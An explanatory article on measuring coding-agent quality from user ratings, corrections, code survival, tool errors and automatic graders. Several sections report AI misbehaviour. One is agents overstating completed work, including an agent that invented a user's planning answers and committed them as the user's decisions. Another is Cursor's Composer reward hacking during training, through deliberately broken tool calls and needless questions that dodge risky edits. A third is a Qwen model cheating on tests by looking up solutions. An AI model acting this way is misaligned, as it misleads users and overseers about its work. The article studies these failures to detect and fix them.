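| Narrowing of the interval | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Claude upgrade | 3.6% | 17.6% | 61.5% |
| Claude to GPT-5 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 26.0% |
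| Visible plan | 4.2% | 50.9% | 65.0% |
| Memory limit | 2.8% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| Average | 4.0% | 19.0% | 39.5% |
| Standard formula | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

Logistic regression's average gain is close to what the formula predicts, but the random forest's is almost ten times the predicted gain. The forest's correlation is only slightly higher than logistic regression's, so better predictions can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation between tests mainly to how well the predictor explains the sessions in each one. By that explanation, the 65% gain in the plan test would require a correlation of about 0.96 in that test, which is very hard to reconcile with the overall correlation of 0.29.

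A more likely explanation is that the forest predicted ratings it had already seen in training. Prediction-powered inference requires that predictions for the rated sessions be no better informed than those for the unrated ones. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) covers methods of this kind, and its only assumption about the predictor is that it was trained independently of the sample. A random forest can nearly memorise its training data, so if it predicts ratings for the same sessions, it looks far more accurate than it is and the interval is too narrow. A model that memorised every rating and learned nothing else would appear to narrow the interval by 78%.

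*MEC* (2026), a paper on a related estimator, calls this reuse "double-dipping". The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses. The analyst divides the rated sessions into, say, five groups and predicts each group's ratings with a model trained on the other four. Chen and colleagues describe doing this for their accuracy scores, which is why the 0.29 is credible, but they don't describe doing it for the confidence intervals.

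This explanation fits the pattern in the table, because tree-based models memorise more readily than a regularised logistic regression. The memory test is the exception, with small gains for all three predictors. That would make sense if its sessions were not in the training data, but this is a guess. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and someone would have to recompute the intervals with cross-fitted predictions to settle it. Outsiders should be able to do this if Chen and colleagues release the code and session features, as they say they will.

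If the intervals narrow by only 4% and the estimates stay the same, the interval would be about −2.6 to 12.6 for the Claude upgrade and −2.3 to 8.5 for the visible plan. Both include zero, so neither effect would be statistically significant. The drop with GPT-5 would remain significant, but it was already significant using the ratings alone. Until someone rechecks the intervals, a team should treat PULSE as a way to gain a few percent in precision.

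### When raters choose themselves

Users also decide for themselves whether to rate, a problem that cross-fitting wouldn't solve. Chen and colleagues note that the method requires the rated and unrated sessions to come from the same distribution. A voluntary prompt can't ensure this, but a developer could by picking sessions at random and getting a rating for every one.

Suppose that half of 1,000 sessions deserve five stars and half deserve three, so the true average is 4.0. Users rate 8% of the good sessions and 2% of the poor ones, so the developer receives 40 fives and 10 threes, which average 4.6. If the features can't distinguish good sessions from poor ones, the model will predict about 4.6 for both rated and unrated sessions. U − P is then zero, and the estimate stays at 4.6. Collecting more sessions would narrow the interval around this estimate without bringing it closer to 4.0.

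*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) studies this problem in an experiment with house prices. The experimenters made expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to have a known price, then tried several estimators. Every estimator was biased, including the classical one that uses only the known prices, and the bias generally grew as the selection got stronger.

Chen and colleagues compared their rated and unrated sessions on all 15 features. Most differences were small, but raters sent more messages. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.32, which means that a randomly chosen rated session has more messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about 66% of the time. The predictions can partly correct for this, because message count is one of the model's inputs. But the comparison can't rule out that, among sessions with the same features, users rate more often when they are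 pleased, or when they are angry. Nobody knows how satisfied the silent users were. The seven fault labels also depend on what users chose to write.

In an A/B test, some of this bias cancels out. If pleased users are four times as likely to rate under both versions, both averages will be too high, but the difference between them may still be roughly right. The bias doesn't cancel this way when the change being tested also affects who rates. GPT-5 users sent fewer messages, and people who send fewer messages are less likely to rate, so the two groups of raters may not be comparable. A team could check by paying a random sample of users to rate their sessions and comparing the results with the voluntary ratings.

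### Training a grader on merged code

Even an unbiased average can't show where a mistake happened, and neither can a thumbs-down. Averaging can also hide a mistake. If a user rates three stretches of work in a session five, two and five stars, PULSE records 4.0. The two-star rating narrows the search to one stretch, but that stretch can still contain dozens of steps.

In later work on OpenHands, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used the fate of the code instead of ratings. They object that a rating may reflect a surface impression or an accidental click, and that the user may give it before discovering a bug. They divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared itself finished. They then looked for two outcomes:

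- **Merge:** whether the project accepted the pull request, a proposed set of code changes, that the segment contributed to.
- **Code survival:** the share of the segment's added or changed lines that remained in the final merged version.

Code survival assigns credit to individual segments more precisely than merges do. If an agent writes 100 lines in one segment and the user has 80 of them replaced in the next, the first segment scores 0.2, while a merge would count as a success for both. But outcome labels were about as scarce as ratings, with only 6% of segments having a merge label and 4% a survival label.

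To make use of the other segments, Wang and colleagues had o3 label every segment with 24 features, similar to those in PULSE but based on the agent's actions as well as the user's messages. They then trained a small language model, which they call a critic, to predict both the features and the outcome. They evaluated the critic by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure; guessing would score 0.5. The critic scored 0.69 on survival and 0.58 on merges. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks, where success means passing automated tests, scored 0.45 to 0.48 on the same outcomes.

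The 0.69 is less reliable than it appears. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of turning survival into a training target, and the other two scored 0.51 and 0.54. The extra features also improved the result on survival but worsened it on merges. Without them, a critic scored 0.65 on survival and 0.64 on merges.

The critic would also be poor at detecting failures. About 54% of the test segments counted as successes. The critic recognised 87% of these, and its predictions of success were right 60% of the time. These figures imply that it flagged only about a third of the unsuccessful segments, and that about a third of its flags were wrong. It could still help a reviewer decide which traces to read first. Outcome labels exist only for work that reached a pull request, so the test can't show how well the critic recognises abandoned work.

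Wang and colleagues also checked which features were associated with success in real use. Segments in which the user expressed frustration succeeded about as often as the others; the difference was one percentage point and could easily be chance. Incomplete code, which lowered success by 21 points on the benchmarks, made no clear difference in real use either. A request to remove or undo work had the largest significant effect, lowering success by 13 points. Part of this effect comes from the measure itself, because undoing work deletes the lines that survival counts. Still, a team that wants to know whether users kept an agent's work should pay more attention to requests to undo it than to expressions of frustration.

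## SWE-chat: corrections, interruptions and discarded code

Wang and colleagues could check what happened to the code only when the work reached a pull request. Commits, the smaller units in which programmers save changes to a project's history, allow more frequent checks. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding sessions together with the commits they led to. The September 2026 version has 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, and is more than three times the size of the first release in April.

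The sessions come from developers who installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that stores the log of an agent session alongside the commit and attributes each committed line to the agent or the person. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 16% came from Entire.io's own repository. The 589 users are early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, so their habits may differ from those of programmers working on private company code.

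### Labelling pushback

Baumann and colleagues use the word pushback for a prompt that resists or redirects what the agent has just done. They distinguish three types:

- **Correction:** the user supplies missing information or changes the agent's direction.
- **Rejection:** the user refuses or undoes the work without offering a fix.
- **Failure report:** the user reports that the result doesn't work.

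Two of the researchers labelled 90 prompts independently. Their kappa was 0.89 on whether a prompt was pushback, and 0.83 when they also had to choose the type. A small open model, Qwen-3.5-9B, then labelled the whole dataset, reading the full transcript up to each prompt. On 100 prompts with agreed human labels, it chose the right label 67% of the time and correctly separated pushback from other prompts 79% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 74% and 83% but cost much more to run.

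The model labelled 45.7% of prompts in the Claude Code sessions as pushback. This figure is rough because the model mislabels about 21% of prompts. If every error were a prompt wrongly labelled as pushback, the true share would be about 25%. If every error were pushback that the model missed, it would be about 67%. If the model mislabelled pushback and other prompts at the same 21% rate, the true share would be about 43%.

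Even with perfect labels, this wouldn't measure how often the agent makes mistakes, because a correction can also be a change of mind. One example in the labelling instructions is "on second thought, skip the tests".

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from the first SWE-chat release. GPT-5.4 looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. A second pass checked each episode against the quoted messages and kept 54%. In many of the rejected episodes, the criticism came from GPT-5.4 and not the developer, or GPT-5.4 had counted work as skipped because it didn't appear in the log.

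In command-line sessions like those in SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues kept about one episode for every 20 user turns. An episode can cover several messages, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the 46% of prompts that contain pushback. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the pushback is ordinary steering.

### Why programmers object so often

Users push back in nearly half of all SWE-chat prompts, whereas Potts and Sudhof found that most failures in general chat drew no reaction. Much of the difference comes from how long users stay. SWE-chat sessions average about 13 prompts, while most of the WildChat conversations that Potts and Sudhof sampled had only one. Without opening requests, repeated requests make up 43% of the messages in Jin and colleagues' WildChat counts, close to the SWE-chat figure. The definitions differ, so the match may be partly coincidence.

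Programmers have good reason to continue, because they usually need working code before they can move on. They can test the code by running it, and an error message gives them something definite to report. Pasting it into the chat is often the quickest way to get a repair. The finance manager in the revenue example can't test an answer this way. The SWE-chat users are also unusually demanding. The most common type, which Baumann and colleagues call the expert nitpicker, keeps a stable goal and makes precise technical corrections. Users who can't easily check a product's answers will probably raise far fewer objections for the same number of failures.

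### Interruptions and questions

Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. An interruption looks like stronger evidence of a mistake than a later prompt, because the user has stopped the agent in the middle of its work. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. These were the most common:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
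|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The requirements had changed | 5% |

Only about a third of the interruptions were corrections, and some of those supplied context that the user had left out. The last three reasons, 19% in total, can apply even when the agent has made no mistake.

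The timing of an interruption can help separate these cases. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just as Claude Code presented a finished plan, although the tool call for presenting a plan makes up only 0.1% of all calls. In these turns, the user is redirecting the work before any code has changed. The plan may be wrong, or reading it may have given the user a better idea.

How often users interrupt also depends on their experience with the agent. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. A new user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also be better at spotting trouble, or may attempt harder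 tasks.

The interruption rate can therefore rise because the mix of users changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose experienced users' share of all turns grows from 20% to 60%. If they interrupt 9% of their turns and other users interrupt 5%, the overall rate would rise from 5.8% to 7.4%.

A product change can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action by default on several subscription plans. Users may interrupt more because they can no longer refuse actions in advance, or less because they have stopped watching. Interruption rates from before the change are therefore a poor baseline for later rates.

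The agent's questions are another possible signal, since they may mark points where the task was unclear. In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Anthropic, by contrast, found that Claude Code asked more often than people interrupted. Baumann and colleagues call the low figure surprising but don't explain it. Their example of a clarification uses a dedicated question tool, so they may have missed questions that the agent asked in ordinary text. Neither count measures whether the agent asked when it needed to, since an agent that confidently makes a wrong assumption doesn't ask.

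### Code that users keep or discard

To measure how much of the agent's code users kept, Baumann and colleagues replayed every file edit in order, marked each line the agent introduced, and compared the result with the commit. They could do this reliably for only 48% of sessions, because one session can contribute to several commits and one commit can contain code from several sessions. Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. Users discarded about 30%, and agents overwrote about 8%, usually after the user objected.

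The figure was 44.3% in the April release. The rise may reflect better agents, but the number of repositories also grew from 205 to 707 and the share of Claude Code sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

Users kept more of the code when the agent wrote all of it. Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, human-only if it wrote none of them, and collaborative otherwise.

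| Coding mode | Share of sessions | Agent's lines that reached a commit | Security warnings introduced per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 25.0% | Not included | 0.12 |
| Collaborative | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Vibe coding | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Baumann and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher survival in vibe coding: the agent's code may have suited the task better, or users may have examined it less. Security warnings from a program that scans code for known weaknesses favour the second explanation. Vibe-coded commits introduced about three times as many warnings per line as collaborative ones. The warnings show that code can survive without being safe, but they don't settle which explanation is right, because the groups may have been building different things and a third of all the warnings concern a single practice in configuring GitHub's automation.

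Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users who face constant permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could easily become just as inattentive when they commit a large set of changes.

The definitions also produce part of the difference. If a user throws away half of the agent's code and writes a replacement by hand, the session counts as collaborative, so a vibe-coding session is by definition one in which the user replaced almost nothing. The survival figures also leave out human-only sessions, so a user who discarded everything the agent wrote and committed only handwritten code doesn't lower the 59%.

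Discarded code isn't always bad code, either. A user may delete a temporary test script after it has served its purpose, or drop a feature that worked but turned out to be unnecessary. Baumann and colleagues examined 100 deletions and found that in 92 cases the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form. Most of these deletions were therefore real and not just moved code, but the check doesn't show why users deleted the code.

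### Sessions that nobody recorded

Entire.io publishes logs through commits, so SWE-chat may have no record of a session if the user abandons the agent's work without committing any of it. This is the dataset's most serious gap, because the missing sessions probably include many of the worst failures.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the success of each recorded session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. If a is the share of all sessions that users abandoned without a record, and each of those scores zero, the average for all sessions is

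73.2 × (1 − a).

Baumann and colleagues calculate this for three shares of missing sessions. The average falls to 65.9 with 10% missing, 58.6 with 20% and 51.2 with 30%. Nobody knows the real share. A score of zero is also harsh, because a user may learn something useful from a session without committing any code. If the missing sessions averaged 30 points, losing 20% of them would lower the average to 64.6.

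Missing sessions can even make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose users abandon 30 of 100 sessions with the old version of an agent, and the other 70 average 75 points. With a new version, 20 of those 30 sessions end in a commit instead and score 40 each. The recorded average falls from 75 to 67, but if abandoned sessions count as zero, the average for all 100 rises from 52.5 to 60.5. A team can avoid this by counting every session when it starts, even if it stores nothing else about the ones that users abandon.

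The ratings of the recorded sessions can also be misleading, because the grader is instructed to treat it as a good sign when the user signs off or moves on to a new topic. A coding session that ended like the revenue run could therefore score well.

### Overstated success

Users are especially likely to miss a mistake when the agent's report is wrong too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research group Transluce, looked for such reports in 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. Claude Opus 5, a language model, compared the agent's messages to the user with the tool results in the trace. It flagged a session if the messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete, or better tested, than the evidence supported.

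The grader flagged 34.7% of the sessions and rated 1.8% as severe. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask the user a series of planning questions, but the broken question tool returned an empty answer sixteen times. The agent invented a choice for each question and committed a file that recorded these choices as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from. Anyone who counted questions as a sign of careful work would have rated this session highly.

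Many of the other cases are much milder. The grader's instructions count a single unsupported claim, even if it concerns a side issue or the agent corrects it later. One example in the instructions is an agent that listed a menu link as verified although it couldn't log in to see the page. Transluce had a second model challenge only the severe verdicts, so the 34.7% figure was checked less than the 1.8% figure. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the overall rate was 5.7%. The users, tasks and models differed, so no single rate applies to coding agents in general.

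Tang and colleagues counted an inaccurate report only when a developer objected to it. Such reports made up 23% of their 16,118 episodes, or about 3,600, so they affected at most 18% of sessions. The samples and definitions differ, but the lower figure is what one would expect if users did not object to many overstated reports. Comparing the agent's claims with its tool results can find these cases without the user's help.

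### From a correction to the faulty step

A correction gives a reviewer a place to start reading. SWE-chat averages about nine tool calls per prompt, so if the mistake happened in the latest turn, the reviewer typically has only a few steps to check. The search can be much longer if the turn was long (one in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more) or if the user noticed the mistake many turns after it happened.

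The wording of the correction also affects whether the cause can be identified. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, an agent joined two commands with a symbol that the user's command line didn't accept. The user pasted the error, which identified the faulty command exactly. In another, an agent reported that all ten parts of a task were complete, and the user then got a database error about a missing column called "extra_ips". The error suggests a database problem, but the agent might have forgotten to write the change, written it without applying it, or tested a different database. Tang and colleagues labelled the cause "cannot determine".

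They gave that label to 27% of all episodes, and to nearly half of those involving faulty code or an inaccurate report. Broken rules, the most common type of episode at 38%, were easier to explain, and in about three quarters of them the agent had failed to follow a clear instruction. A reviewer can look for the action that broke the rule, but will still need other evidence to learn why the agent ignored it. These labels are uncertain, since two researchers chose the same cause in only 65 of 100 sampled episodes.

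Researchers can test whether a correction points to something important by rerunning the session without the action that provoked it. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with a language model in the role of the user. They told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. The agent that avoided them did better in 52 sessions, worse in 23 and tied in the other 14.

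The scoring method partly explains this result. The score is higher when the simulated user sends fewer messages, and a user has less to object to when the agent avoids the disputed action. Kim and colleagues were also testing their simulated user, and with three other simulators the difference was small enough to be due to chance. To test a particular diagnosis, a developer could use the same method but score only whether the finished work met the user's goals.

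## Cursor and Kiro: measures taken from use, without asking the user

A company that runs a coding agent can collect evidence like SWE-chat's every day and use it to find faults in its product. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, have published accounts of doing this. The companies measured their own products in all cases, and they give few details such as sample sizes.

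### Keep rate and follow-up messages

Cursor runs A/B tests of changes to its harness. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz, 2026) describes two measures of whether the agent did good work. One is the keep rate, the share of the agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. If an agent writes 200 lines, of which 180 remain after an hour and 120 after a month, the keep rate is 90% at one hour and 60% at one month.

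Early loss of the agent's code suggests that the user had to rewrite it or ask for a repair. Later loss is more ambiguous because the project may have changed. SWE-chat's survival figure stops at the commit, whereas a keep rate measured over weeks also covers code that users commit and later replace.

For the other measure, a language model reads the user's replies to the agent's first output and judges whether the user was satisfied. Heule and Katz consider it a strong sign of success when the user moves on to the next feature, and a reliable sign of failure when the user pastes a stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes).

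Many replies are less clear. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) had a language model label about 536,000 exchanges between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the team's company. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team instructed the model to choose "neutral" when in doubt, and notes that satisfied users typically go straight to their next request. Cursor would count many of those neutral replies as successes. Counting all of them that way would raise the satisfaction rate from 3.5% to about 80%. The negative share depends less on this choice, so it is the better figure to follow over time.

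Differences between versions of an agent can be very small. In November 2025, Cursor tested semantic search, which finds code by meaning rather than exact wording. According to ZenML's *Enhancing AI coding agent performance with custom semantic search* (2025), code retention rose by 0.3% overall and 2.6% in large codebases, and follow-ups from dissatisfied users fell by 2.2%.

Detecting an effect this small takes a lot of data. Suppose users keep 80% of changes with the old version and 80.3% with the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about 280,000 independent changes per version. With 1,000 per version, it could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more. A small team can still use discarded code to choose which traces to read, but it will rarely have enough data to compare two similar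 versions.

### Tool errors and their expected rates

Cursor also tracks errors in the agent's tool calls, because a fall in the keep rate doesn't identify its cause. Heule and Katz treat every error of an unknown type as a bug in the harness, and an alert goes off when a tool's rate of unknown errors exceeds a fixed threshold. Other errors are a normal part of an agent's work, and Cursor sorts them into classes. InvalidArguments and UnexpectedEnvironment cover the model's mistakes and contradictions in the information it has, and ProviderError covers outages at outside providers. Other classes cover timeouts and calls that the user aborted.

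A fixed threshold works badly for these classes. A file search may time out because the search tool is faulty, or because the codebase is huge and the model wrote an inefficient query. Cursor therefore compares each error rate with its usual level. It keeps a separate baseline for each tool and model because some models make more mistakes with a given tool than others do.

For example, suppose two models edit files, and Cursor's developers release a new version of the harness. These invented figures are for InvalidArguments errors.

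| | Edits per day | Usual error rate | Error rate after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40,000 | 2% | 6% |
| Model B | 60,000 | 6% | 6% |
| Both | 100,000 | 4.4% | 6% |

Model A's new rate is three times its own baseline, and with 40,000 edits a day the rise can't plausibly be chance. An alert set at 8% for every model would miss the rise, and the new rate would look normal beside model B's.

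The breakdown also narrows the search for a cause. The error class makes a supplier outage unlikely, and model B's steady rate makes a general fault in file editing unlikely. If model A's other tools also have their usual error rates, the developer can focus on how the release changed model A's editing tool and read some of the failed calls. Suppose these calls show that the model is replacing strings of text, while the tool now requires a patch, a different format for describing changes. Heule and Katz explain that Anthropic's models learned to edit by replacing strings and OpenAI's by writing patches, and that a model makes more mistakes with the unfamiliar format. The developer can test the diagnosis by restoring the old format for half of model A's users. If the diagnosis is right, their error rate should return to 2% while the other half's stays at 6%.

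Baselines are less useful for tools that the agent rarely calls. A tool with 50 calls a day and a usual error rate of 2% averages one error a day, but by chance alone it will have three or more on about 8% of days. If three errors triggered an alert, a company with 200 such combinations of tool and model would get about 16 false alerts a day.

Heule and Katz report that Cursor cut unexpected tool errors by a factor of ten during a focused effort in early 2026. Each week, an automated agent searches the logs for problems that are new or have recently increased, and opens tickets for them. Fewer errors should help even when the agent would have recovered from them, because a failed call can make its later decisions worse. But Heule and Katz acknowledge that error rates don't directly measure whether the agent did a good job.

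This limitation matters when a company uses error rates to check that a cheaper agent is still as good. *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs* (Yee, 2026) reports that Cursor cut users' token costs by 7% without reducing quality. One change was to load the descriptions of rarely used tools only when needed. To test it, Cursor tracked token use, cost, latency, tool errors and overall usage. An agent that confidently wrote the wrong code could do well on the first four measures, and usage might take weeks to fall.

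### Kiro's silent search failures

Alerts based on a usual rate also miss faults that have been there from the start, because the baseline already includes them. Kiro's file search had such a fault, and the searches didn't even produce errors.

An agent searching all the Python files in a project will often use the pattern `*.py`. In ripgrep, a popular search program, this pattern also covers files in subfolders. Kiro's search tool requires `**/*.py` to include subfolders, but the tool's description didn't mention the difference. The agent therefore searched for files that existed, got no results and treated them as missing. The harness recorded each search as a success because the tool had run without an error.

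Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* (2026) reports that over a quarter of searches failed this way, affecting about 23% of sessions. After each failure, the agent opened files one by one, tried other searches or explored the folders, which took about five extra turns (apparently the agent's own steps, not user messages). Even if each affected session had only one failed search, that averages more than one wasted step per session over all Kiro sessions. Kiro's developers added one line to the tool description, and the share of incorrect patterns fell from 26.1% to 0.3%.

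No user could realistically have reported this fault. The agent usually found another way to the file, so the user saw a finished task that had perhaps taken a little longer than necessary. Users don't know how many steps a task should take, and one who looked at the search would have seen an ordinary pattern and a successful call. A thumbs-down button wouldn't have helped either, because the finished code could still be good.

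A developer reading a single trace would probably have missed the fault too. Searches often return nothing because the file doesn't exist, and the agent is then right to look elsewhere. The search itself was reasonable given the evidence the agent had, since the tool description didn't mention a problem with the pattern. To find the fault, the developer would have had to know that the file existed and how this tool interpreted the pattern.

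The fault is much easier to see across many traces. A developer could group searches by the form of their pattern and compare how often each form returns nothing. If `*.py` returned nothing far more often than `**/*.py`, the developer could rerun some of the empty searches on the same code with the longer pattern to check whether the files were there.

Kiro found the fault with a more general method. Every day, a language model examines thousands of sampled sessions, traces what the agent tried and how it recovered, and proposes a lesson that could apply to other tasks. The system compares the lesson with those already stored, and raises its confidence rating as the same pattern appears in more sessions. Kiro's team then reviews and ships the repairs. The search fault shows that the method can work, but Kiro doesn't report how many proposed lessons were wrong, so its reliability is unknown.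 The sample also excludes business customers by default, so it could miss faults that mainly affect large company codebases.

Kiro compared the search patterns before and after the repair, without a control group. This is good enough to show that the repair changed the patterns, because a drop from 26.1% to 0.3% right after a change to the relevant instruction is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It is weaker evidence that users benefited, since Kiro doesn't report whether sessions became shorter or more tasks succeeded.

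A similar-looking fault needed a different repair. Agents often wrote commands such as `cd src && npm test` to change folder and run the tests, but Kiro's command tool rejects `cd` and has a separate setting for the folder. These commands always failed. The failures occurred in 18% of sessions, and agents took an average of 2.7 turns to recover. Because the failures produced errors, monitoring like Cursor's could have caught them. The tool description already explained the correct method, but the models kept using the common form, so Kiro made the harness convert the command automatically and remind the agent of the correct form. The reported fall to about 0% of sessions is a projection.

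### Training on users' behaviour

Cursor has also used its measures to train Composer, its own coding model, through reinforcement learning. In this method, developers score a model's behaviour and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor gives users the current model, turns their reactions into scores, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version.

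In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or confidence intervals. If the changes are relative and 20% of follow-ups were dissatisfied before, that is about six fewer dissatisfied follow-ups per thousand. Measures unrelated to the training would be more convincing. Cursor derived the training scores from users' reactions and the model's edits, so a model that exploited a flaw in the scoring could also look better in the test.

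Composer did exploit such flaws. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a bad score. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average (0.3 − 0.7), so a broken call that scores nothing is better. Training could produce this behaviour without rewarding broken calls, because each failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely and broken calls relatively more likely.

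Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data and scoring them as failures, at −1, which is worse than the −0.4 for trying. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem, but a count of invalid calls by model, like the one Heule and Katz describe, should reveal it. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor also trained on the specific step that went wrong. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company inserted a hint about better tools after an incorrect call and used the corrected output to teach the model.

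Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user needless questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The keep rate has the same weakness. Suppose an agent works on 1,000 tasks of equal size, and users keep 90% of its code on the 800 easy tasks and 40% on the 200 hard ones. The keep rate is 80%. If the agent asks a question instead of editing on every hard task, the keep rate rises to 90%, but users keep 10% less code in total. The model that reads follow-up messages may not detect this either, because a user who politely answers a question doesn't sound dissatisfied.

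Cursor caught this through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues chart the percentage of edits over time, and say it would have dropped steeply if they hadn't intervened. They changed the scoring to stabilise it, but don't give the new formula. Penalising every question would have discouraged useful ones too. Kiro found sessions in which the agent guessed at the meaning of an ambiguous request, built the wrong thing and had to start again, when one question would have avoided the extra work.

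Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for an agent to get away with cheating, because they complain if they don't get what they need. This is plausible for an agent that keeps asking questions, but users can't object to faults they don't notice. *The Verification Horizon* argues that every automatic measure only approximates what users want, and that training widens the gap. When the Qwen Team trained a model to pass software tests, the model also learned to cheat, for example by looking up the published solution. Filtering out poor tasks and monitoring the model's actions cut the share of tasks it solved by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56%, and raised the share it solved honestly from 40.22% to 60.53%.

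The Qwen Team also trained a model on its engineers' reactions, but used stored conversations instead of a live product, so the model couldn't learn by trial that asking a needless question avoids criticism. The team evaluated it on coding benchmarks, which don't depend on users' reactions. Training that made criticised responses less likely and praised ones more likely produced a model that solved 59.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same conversations.

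Leaving the criticised responses out of training lowered the model's average on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving them slightly less weight raised it to 44.4%. The Qwen Team concludes that criticised responses still contain useful material. This makes sense for an agent, since a response with one bad step may also contain twenty good ones, and the user's complaint counts against every step.

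Longer runs will probably make this problem worse, because each complaint will cover more steps. Jackson and colleagues say Composer currently gets a reaction within an hour of most edits, but they expect future agents to work alone for several hours at a time. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging a finished result.

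## The corrupted-answer experiment: what automatic graders miss

When users give little feedback, developers can use an automatic grader to judge the agent's work. Graders that are ordinary programs are cheap to run and consistent, but they check only what someone specified in advance and can be too strict. Anthropic describes a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. The score rose to 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive harness. Developers often use a language model to grade open-ended work such as reports, because it can accept any reasonable wording of a correct answer.

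### How a language model grades a run

The grading model needs a rubric, which states the criteria, and evidence to judge. For the revenue run, one criterion might be that the figures cover the whole quarter. A grader given only the final answer will probably pass the run, but one that is also given the trace can detect the stale table and fail the run.

The task is easier still if the grader has the correct total from the ledger. Developers call a known correct answer a reference. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders without a reference tend to pass too many wrong answers, while graders that rely only on references can reject correct answers that the references omit. A live product rarely has references, because nobody has worked out the answers in advance.

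Anthropic recommends using a separate grader for each quality, such as accuracy or tone, and letting each one answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence to decide. Without that option, a grader that isn't shown where the revenue figures came from has to guess.

The model can either judge one answer against the rubric (pass/fail grading) or pick the better of two answers to the same request (pairwise grading). Pairwise grading is useful for comparing two versions of an agent, but when both answers are wrong, one can still win. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* points out that it is also of limited use when there is no second answer. A live agent usually makes one attempt per request, so a developer looking for failures needs pass/fail grading.

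### Breaking good answers and repairing them

The WildChat training experiments did not show whether user feedback is too noisy to help or whether the grader misjudged the results. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested the second possibility using answers with known errors.

The experiment started with answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then corrupted each answer in four ways, changing as little as possible.

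| Corruption | Original | Corrupted version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed cause | Inflation led the central bank to raise interest rates | The rise in interest rates led to the inflation |
| Missing detail | A command that deletes inactive accounts | The same command without the condition, so it deletes every account |
| Swapped entity | Load the pandas library to edit a table | Load the numpy library instead |
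| Reversed logic | Install only if the user is an administrator | Install only if the user isn't one |

This produced 2,000 corrupted answers. Human annotators checked 64 of them and agreed that 92% were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short comment on each answer explaining how to fix the error, in the style of a hurried user.

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, then revised each corrupted answer, once with the comment and once with only an instruction to improve the answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the comment and judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

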